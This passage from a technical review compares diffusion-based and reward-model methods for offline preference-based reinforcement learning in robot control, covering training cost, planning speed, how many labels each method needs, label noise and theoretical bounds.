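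A method compared with a score of 22.7 for the baseline would look far better than one compared with a score of 88.8 for the same baseline, even if both methods were equally good. Comparisons within one paper avoid some of this problem because one group ran most of the methods, but they still depend on how well that group tuned its baselines. The most convincing evidence would come from a group with no method of its own running FTB, CAMP, C-DPR and DTR on the same labels with the same evaluation rules.

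### The cost of training

FTB's locomotion results take 12 times as long to produce as those of the reward-model baselines, and 23 times as much memory. Zhang and colleagues report these figures for one run:

| Benchmark | OPRL or Preference Transformer | FTB |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL | 3 hours, 1 GB | 36 hours, 23 GB |
| Meta-World | 3 hours, 1 GB | 15 hours, 8 GB |

Training the diffusion model takes almost all of FTB's time. Ranking the unlabelled trajectories takes about two minutes, and generating the improved trajectories and cloning them takes between 30 minutes and two hours. The network's attention layers relate every time step to every other, so the computation they need grows with the square of the episode's length. Zhang and colleagues suggest training the diffusion model on compressed trajectories to reduce this computation.

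The extra hours are easy to justify for Button Press or Sweep-Into, where the reward models mostly failed, but hard to justify for HalfCheetah and Walker2D, where the reward models did about as well. A dozen reward-model runs would take the same amount of compute, and some of those runs could go into larger ensembles. With scripted labels, OPRL's ensemble raised the plain reward model's average from 69.4 to 79.5.

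Once trained, FTB acts as quickly as its competitors because its final policy is a small two-layer network. CAMP is slow both to train and to run. Yu and colleagues report about 30 hours of training on D4RL, and the planner must then denoise a new plan for every action. They report a denoising time of 15.2 milliseconds per step. If that means each of the 200 denoising steps, one action takes about three seconds and a 1,000-step episode about 50 minutes.

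C-DPR adds the least computation of the three, because it only scores recorded steps with a small network. Pang and colleagues don't report training times, but C-DPR's computation should be much closer to an ordinary reward model's than to FTB's.

### Faster planners

Two recent planners remove most of the delay in choosing actions. Both learn from true rewards, so their scores are not evidence about preference learning, but their techniques could speed up planners like CAMP.

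*Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that saves time by reusing its previous plan. It fully denoises only the next action and leaves later ones increasingly noisy, since distant details will probably change. After the robot acts, the planner moves the plan forward by one step, adds pure noise at the end and usually applies one more denoising step to the whole plan, which is enough to finish denoising the next action. It maintains 64 candidate plans, keeps the best eight at each step and copies them to make 64 again. If the estimated value of the plan changes too abruptly, the planner starts over, which happened about once every 37 steps on locomotion tasks.

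On those tasks, one decision took 0.086 seconds, compared with 0.734 for Diffuser and 1.65 for Decision Diffuser. The average score was 79.4, between Diffuser's 77.5 and Decision Diffuser's 81.8. A version that plans only states, then infers the actions, scored 82.1 and took 0.125 seconds per decision. Diffuser's performance dropped quickly when Guo and colleagues made it replan less often, so reusing an old plan without refining it does not work nearly as well.

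*Consistency Trajectory Planning* (Wang, Hiraoka and Tsuruoka, 2025) instead trains a second network to turn noise into a finished plan in one or two steps. This network learns to reproduce the results of an ordinary diffusion model, which has to be trained first. On a Walker2D task, the fast planner took about 15 milliseconds per plan, compared with 1,900 for Diffuser with 20 denoising steps, and scored slightly higher. On the nine locomotion datasets, it averaged 83.0 with two steps, compared with 81.8 for Decision Diffuser.

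The two groups measured quite different times for Diffuser, so their speed-ups are not directly comparable. Still, for a robot that acts 30 times a second, 15 milliseconds would be fast enough and 86 milliseconds would be too slow.

The one-step planner would also be easier to adapt to preference labels. It generates plans without reward information, then uses a critic trained on true returns to choose the best one. A score model trained on comparisons could replace the critic. The planner that refines old plans uses a value network throughout denoising, and it uses the latest reward to decide when to start afresh. Without a reward function, a learned reward would have to supply that signal while the robot acts.

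Neither technique would speed up FTB much, because generation takes up at most two hours of a run that lasts 15 hours on Meta-World and 36 on D4RL. Training a second, faster generator would probably take more time than it saved.

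## Do diffusion methods need fewer preference labels?

The published experiments don't show whether diffusion methods need fewer preference labels. A direct test would train a diffusion method and an ordinary reward model on the same pairs, at perhaps 5, 15, 50, 500 and 2,000 labels, and plot each method's performance against the number of labels. The horizontal distance between the curves would show how many labels diffusion saves at a given level of performance. For example, if the diffusion method scored 75 with 100 labels and the reward model needed 400, diffusion would save three quarters of the labels at that score. A lead at a single label count doesn't show how many labels diffusion saves, because the reward model may have stopped improving by then, in which case more labels would never close the gap.

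The test would need several random draws of the pairs, since with 5 or 15 labels the result depends heavily on which pairs are drawn. It would also need a policy trained on a constant reward, to show what score is possible without labels.

Ng and colleagues came closest to answering this question. They tested preference inversion against several baselines using 10 to 100 scripted comparisons, but their planner and the fine-tuned baselines started from different pretrained models. The evidence for FTB and DPR is weaker.

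### FTB's 15 labels

Zhang and colleagues used 15 scripted labels for each locomotion task and reran the competing preference methods themselves. They also tested every method on human labels that Kim and colleagues had collected. They don't give the size of those human sets, but they describe 15 labels as far fewer than Kim and colleagues used. Six datasets appear in both tests, with these average scores:

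| Method | 15 scripted labels | Larger human-labelled sets |
|---|---|---|
| FTB | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| OPRL | 79.5 | 76.2 |
| Preference Transformer | 70.9 | 77.8 |
| Plain reward model with IQL | 69.4 | 63.6 |
| IPL | 52.3 | 74.4 |

The source of the labels changed along with their number, so the rows don't show how scores change with the number of labels alone, or that FTB needs only 15. People and scripts often disagree about the same pair, so switching from scripted to human labels could lower a score while the extra labels raised it. OPRL and the plain reward model both did worse with the larger sets, which would be odd if only the number had changed.

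FTB's results give mixed evidence on whether diffusion reduces the number of labels needed. If it does, FTB's lead over other methods should be largest when labels are scarce. With more labels, its lead over Preference Transformer shrank from 15 points to 9, but its lead over OPRL grew from 6 points to more than 10.

Fifteen yes-or-no labels can be enough because each scripted label compares whole episodes, and a good run differs obviously from an early fall. The labels carry at most 15 bits of information, far too little to rank hundreds of trajectories one by one, but a network that learns "keeps moving forward without falling" from a few such pairs can rank most of the rest. In FTB, the score model does this ranking, and it doesn't use diffusion.

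The robot-arm tasks look more favourable, since FTB led OPRL by 33 points there with 30 labels. But FTB also led IQL with the true reward by 9 points, and a perfect reward model trained on unlimited labels would only give IQL that same reward. A shortage of labels therefore seems to explain at most 24 of the 33 points. OPRL may also have been at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues describe their version as an ensemble of reward models and don't mention OPRL's method for choosing which pairs to ask about, which Shin and colleagues designed to save labels.

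### DPR with 2, 50 and 2,000 pairs

Pang and colleagues trained the diffusion reward on 2 or 50 random pairs from the crowd labels and compared the resulting IQL policies with those trained using all 2,000 pairs. Their table calls both versions of the reward "DPR", but the scores in its second half match C-DPR's elsewhere in the paper.

| Datasets | DPR, 2 pairs | DPR, 50 | DPR, 2,000 | C-DPR, 2 pairs | C-DPR, 50 | C-DPR, 2,000 |
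|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 33.9 | 78.3 | 87.5 | 32.8 | 89.6 | 86.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 60.6 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 58.9 | 91.0 | 93.6 |
| Other seven | 69.8 | 74.7 | 76.2 | 70.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| All nine | 64.8 | 76.9 | 78.8 | 65.0 | 81.3 | 79.3 |

Performance levels off at around 50 pairs. C-DPR scored two points lower with 2,000 pairs than with 50, mainly because of drops on Walker2D's medium-replay and Hopper's medium-expert data. Pang and colleagues suggest that ambiguous labels may mislead the model. The 50 pairs may also have been unusually informative by chance. Pang and colleagues don't say whether each of the five runs used its own sample of pairs. If all five used the same sample, the spread between runs would not show how much the results depend on which pairs were chosen.

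The test has no reward-model baseline at 2 or 50 pairs, so it can't establish that diffusion needs fewer labels. C-DPR outscored the MLP with a fortieth of the labels, reaching 81.3 with 50 pairs against the MLP's 72.7 with all 2,000. If the MLP would score 60 with 50 pairs, it needs more labels than that, and C-DPR does need fewer. But if it would already score 72, the MLP has also levelled off by then, and the gap comes from something labels don't affect, such as the shape of the reward. Running the MLP on the same 50 pairs would take little computation and would show which is true.

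The scores with two preference pairs are the most surprising in the table. Each segment has 200 steps, so two pairs give DPR's per-step loss 800 labelled steps, but these come from only four segments, too few to show what makes a good runner. Yet on the seven datasets in the third row, two pairs came within about six points of the score with 2,000. DPR with two pairs and IQL also beat the MLP with 2,000 pairs and TD3+BC, a less suitable algorithm, by 64.8 to 45.9.

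### Good policies from wrong rewards

A likely explanation is that algorithms can do well on these datasets with almost no reward information. Shin and colleagues had already found that using a constant reward did not hurt performance on Hopper's medium dataset. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an earlier version of their study, ran four common offline algorithms with zero or constant rewards and attributed the good results to the algorithms' similarity to behavioural cloning.

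Cloning can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained Hopper policies on three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. These policies often did much better than a clone of the data, and some beat the policy trained on the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the three rewards favours staying upright. Similar effects appeared with several algorithms, including IQL, on dozens of D4RL and Meta-World datasets.

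Li, Misra and colleagues trace the effect to pessimism. An offline algorithm can't test actions missing from its data, so it assigns low values to unfamiliar situations. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the wrong reward is −0.5 at every step, and the algorithm assigns −1 to any step it has no data about. A full run is worth −500. A run that ends in a fall after 300 steps is worth −150 for the recorded steps and −700 for the missing ones, or −850 in total. The algorithm therefore ranks the full run higher, even though the reward penalises every step. This is the "survival instinct" of the title. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect maximises whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the recorded data over the long term.

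Pessimism produces good behaviour only if the policies that stay within the data are good. Recordings often meet this condition, because operators stop an episode when a robot falls or fails, and because they tend to record competent policies. In a small grid world, Li, Misra and colleagues gave the agent a key to reach and lava to avoid, and ended each recording if the agent touched the lava. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key with all three wrong rewards, while a policy trained to imitate the same data failed. But if the recordings favour behaviour that the user doesn't want, even the correct reward may not produce a good policy.

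This changes what a high score means in a comparison of reward models. A more informative figure is the share of the gap between a wrong reward and the true one that the learned reward recovers:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{score with learned reward}-\text{score with wrong reward}}{\text{score with true reward}-\text{score with wrong reward}} .$$

In the medium-sized maze that Shin and colleagues tested, policies scored 134.6 with the true reward and 30.5 with a constant reward, so a learned reward that led to a score of 100 would recover 67% of the gap. On Hopper's medium data, the constant reward did slightly better than the true one, so there is no gap with which to measure a reward's quality. DPR's scores on that dataset are consistent with this, at 72.5 with two pairs and 74.5 with 2,000.

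Li, Misra and colleagues recommend testing with wrong rewards as a standard control. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows that advice. It tests its datasets with all three wrong rewards and treats a dataset as unsuitable if offline learning does well with them. The FTB and DPR experiments have no such control. Shin and colleagues recommend data that varies widely in quality or covers several tasks, and they built new tests this way. In one test, the recordings contain only short trips between random points in a maze, and the user wants the robot to circle the maze counter-clockwise. No recording contains a full lap, so the policy can't succeed by copying the recordings.

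Of the nine locomotion datasets in DPR's test, Hopper medium-replay and HalfCheetah medium-expert responded most to extra labels, so they are the best places to check whether a method needs fewer of them. With 15 scripted labels, the gap between FTB and OPRL on the Hopper dataset was smaller than FTB's own variation between runs. On the HalfCheetah dataset, FTB scored 85.2, the plain reward model 85.6 and Preference Transformer 85.8. So on these two datasets, where the reward matters most, at least one ordinary reward model did about as well as FTB with the same 15 labels. But the ordinary models were inconsistent, since the plain model and Preference Transformer both scored far below OPRL on the Hopper dataset.

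### Mistakes that scripted labels leave out

FTB's 15 labels were all correct because a script computed them from the true return. Human labels contain mistakes, and each mistake does more harm when there are few labels. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 15 are correct is only 21%, and with a 20% error rate it is under 4%. A method that works with 15 perfect labels may need many more labels from people, and the increase could differ between methods.

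Scripts also label close pairs more consistently than people would. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* uses 25-step Meta-World segments, whose true return can reach 250, and labels a pair as a tie if the returns differ by less than 12.5. People don't have such a precise threshold. They guess or miss details, and their mistakes are concentrated in particular kinds of pairs.

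Li, Kethireddy and Das simulated such mistakes in online PbRL, where the agent keeps collecting experience. The table gives the average return on a HalfCheetah running task for a method designed to filter out wrong labels. The columns give the share of labels that were wrong.

| Which labels are wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Pairs of similar segments | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
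| Pairs the reward model is least sure about | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Similar pairs that the model is also unsure about | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

With 40% of labels wrong, random mistakes halved the return compared with 10% wrong, while mistakes on uncertain pairs prevented any learning. The results varied a lot between the five runs, especially for mistakes on uncertain pairs at 10%, so small differences in the table mean little. On Walker, however, mistakes on uncertain pairs usually did less harm than random ones.

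Labeling mistakes can do little harm when the two options are similar. When Li, Kethireddy and Das used a small vision-language model to label images of a cart balancing a pole, 46% of the labels were wrong, close to guessing. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of mistakes fell on random pairs. Most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images, and mislabeling two equally good positions hardly distorts the reward. The result didn't carry over to a harder football task, where none of the models tested could guide the robot to a solution.

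Shin and colleagues choose pairs to label by how much their reward models disagree. They measure disagreement as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of models that predict one particular winner, so they favour pairs on which the models split evenly. People may also find those pairs the hardest to judge, in which case the saving in labels measured with a script could shrink or vanish with human labels.

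None of these tests included a diffusion method, and RoDiF, which was built to tolerate wrong labels, was tested only on random ones. Wrong labels may hurt DPR because it treats every step of a segment wrongly labeled as preferred as good. But an error in a pair of similar segments would do little harm, since their steps are nearly interchangeable. Testing DPR and an MLP with both kinds of mistake at 50 labels would be more informative than another comparison at 2,000.

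### Can trajectory labels support good step rewards?

Both FTB and DPR start from the claim that labels for whole trajectories are a poor basis for step rewards. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) show mathematically that trajectory labels can support near-optimal policies through learned step rewards, but less efficiently as tasks get longer.

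They first consider numerical labels. Each of $n$ recorded trajectories has $H$ steps with hidden rewards between 0 and 1, and the learner sees one noisy number per trajectory whose average is the total reward. Their algorithm, OPAC, learns step rewards and a value function together and evaluates policies pessimistically. With high probability, the gap between the expected return $J$ of the best policy $\pi^*$ and that of the learned policy $\bar\pi$ is at most of the order

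$$J(\pi^*)-J(\bar\pi)\;\lesssim\; H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some state and how often the recorded policy does. If the best policy makes some move ten times as often as the recordings do, $C$ is at least 10. Reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories.

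When the labels are comparisons, Ren and Xie replace the squared error on the numerical labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. The guarantee keeps the same main term, multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model. These constants matter because the better of two very unequal trajectories wins almost every time, so the label gives little information about how much better it is.

Earlier work had shown that a learner may need at least $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories when rewards are recorded at every step. Trajectory labels thus add one factor of $H$ to the number of trajectories needed. Ren and Xie prove that this factor is unavoidable for numerical labels, even in a task with deterministic transitions, two actions per step and good coverage. Their proof covers every algorithm, including diffusion models that skip step rewards. The matching lower bound in the main text is for numerical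 labels, not comparisons.

The extra factor looks less severe if one counts labels instead of trajectories. A trajectory with step rewards contains $H$ labels, so $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ such trajectories contain $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ labels. OPAC also needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectory labels when coverage is good, so judging whole trajectories then takes about as many labels as scoring every step.

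The guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

- The set of reward functions that the learner considers must include the true one.
- Its value functions must be able to represent the intermediate results of the calculation, at least approximately.
- The recordings must cover what the best policy does.
- In the version for comparisons, the labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model with an unweighted sum of rewards, which human judgements often don't.

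OPAC also differs from the usual pipeline, which fits a reward model first and then treats its output as correct. The failure of a plain reward model on Hopper therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

The formula also gives numbers far higher than those used in practice. For a 1,000-step task and a gap of a tenth of the maximum return, it gives about 100 million trajectories with $C=1$, before any constants, whereas FTB used 15 labels. The bound describes the hardest possible tasks, and the benchmarks are evidently much easier. The bound also doesn't include a separate pool of unlabelled trajectories, so it can't show whether diffusion saves labels by learning from them.

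Some goals are much harder to learn from trajectory labels. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if every step goes right, so the outcome is the product of the step results rather than their sum. A person gives labels of this kind when they judge a robot's assembly work only by whether the finished part holds together. Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories needed for such goals can double with every additional step, because almost every recorded attempt fails and one can't tell from a failure which step went wrong. For 20 steps, their bound requires about 260,000 trajectories to get within an eighth of the best success rate. This limit also applies to any offline method.

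### Saving labels without diffusion

Several ordinary methods aim to get more from each label, and a claim that diffusion saves labels should be tested against them.

One way to use fewer human labels is to let the reward model label more pairs itself. SURF, an online method, adds such pseudo-labels to the human ones. In the noise tests by Li, Kethireddy and Das, it often did worst of the four methods compared, probably because a reward model trained on wrong labels repeats its errors in the pseudo-labels. If a model labels 80% of new pairs correctly, 1,000 pseudo-labels contain 200 mistakes, and training on them reinforces the model's existing errors. FTB's ranking of unlabelled trajectories is also pseudo-labelling, so it carries the same risk. The ranking could also supply training pairs to a method without diffusion.

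Ranked lists require fewer labels because they assume preferences are transitive. If A beats B and B beats C, nobody needs to compare A with C. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* learns rewards from such lists. Sorting 100 segments by inserting each new one with a binary search takes at most 573 comparisons, and the finished list orders all 4,950 pairs. A list also gives some information about the strength of preferences, since the first segment probably beats the last by more than it beats the second. However, one wrong answer early in a search can put a segment in the wrong half of the list and reverse dozens of pairs. People's preferences also may not be transitive.

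*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the strength of each preference. People tend to answer faster when one option is clearly better, so response time can indicate strength, as can agreement between annotators. Some people are quicker than others, so ResponseRank compares response times only within groups, such as the answers of one annotator. It ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order.

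Suppose an annotator answers comparison 1 in 1.2 seconds and comparison 2 in 2.3 seconds. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the model's score differences between winner and loser. The probability of the observed order is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1},$$

where the 1 stands for a tie and rewards the model for making both differences positive. With $s_1=1.7$ and $s_2=0.5$, this is 0.42. With the two values swapped, it is 0.17, so training favours a larger difference for the quicker answer. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same either way. If a group has only one comparison, ResponseRank reduces to Bradley-Terry.

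In tests with artificial data, ResponseRank matched a Bradley-Terry model's full-data performance using 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues obtained these figures from curves over a range of dataset sizes, which the diffusion papers lack. On human comparisons of language-model answers, with agreement between annotators as the signal, it needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley-Terry on a separate benchmark. But measuring agreement took four annotations per pair, and someone paying for each annotation might do better to label four different pairs. Response times, which cost nothing extra to collect, didn't help on this dataset.

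The evidence is weaker for control tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues used 5,000 simulated queries on HalfCheetah, Walker2D and two other tasks, with differences in true return as the strength signal. Policies generally improved, but the gains were often within the margin of error.

Better questions could also reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) train a network to predict how the environment responds to actions, then use it to simulate trajectories for people to compare. Their method, MoP-RL, uses a planner that starts with random action sequences, then repeatedly keeps those with the highest predicted reward and samples new ones around them. MoP-RL saves candidates from every round. Early rounds supply varied behaviour, while the last round supplies the trajectories that the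 current reward model rates highest, so people's answers can quickly correct its errors. People then compare the pairs whose answers should reveal most about the reward.

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, an online method that learns from real trials, giving both the same number of labels on each task. With 1,000 labels in a maze navigated from images, MoP-RL succeeded 25% of the time and PEBBLE never succeeded. Adding ten imperfect demonstrations raised MoP-RL's success rate to 69%. With 80 labels on a simulated task of scratching a person's itch, MoP-RL's average reward was −27 and PEBBLE's was −46. MoP-RL led at a fixed number of labels, but the two methods also learn their policies differently, so its preference questions may not explain the lead.

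The main claim for MoP-RL is that it needs fewer runs in the environment. In a simple maze with 60 labels, it succeeded every time after 30 training runs, whereas PEBBLE needed 200. But MoP-RL had already used 1,000 runs to learn the dynamics, and PEBBLE had used 150 to explore. In total, MoP-RL used 1,030 runs and PEBBLE used 350, so MoP-RL saves runs there only if many users share the same dynamics model.

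No published study appears to use a diffusion model to generate the questions in a control task, although the idea follows naturally from MoP-RL. A diffusion planner could generate two futures from the same state for a person to compare. These pairs could include behavior that no recording contains, and generating each future all at once might avoid the errors that build up when a dynamics model predicts one step at a time. However, some futures could contain movements that the robot can't perform, and people's answers about those would be wasted. The natural comparison would be with choosing the most informative recorded pairs, which already saves labels and uses only physically possible movements.
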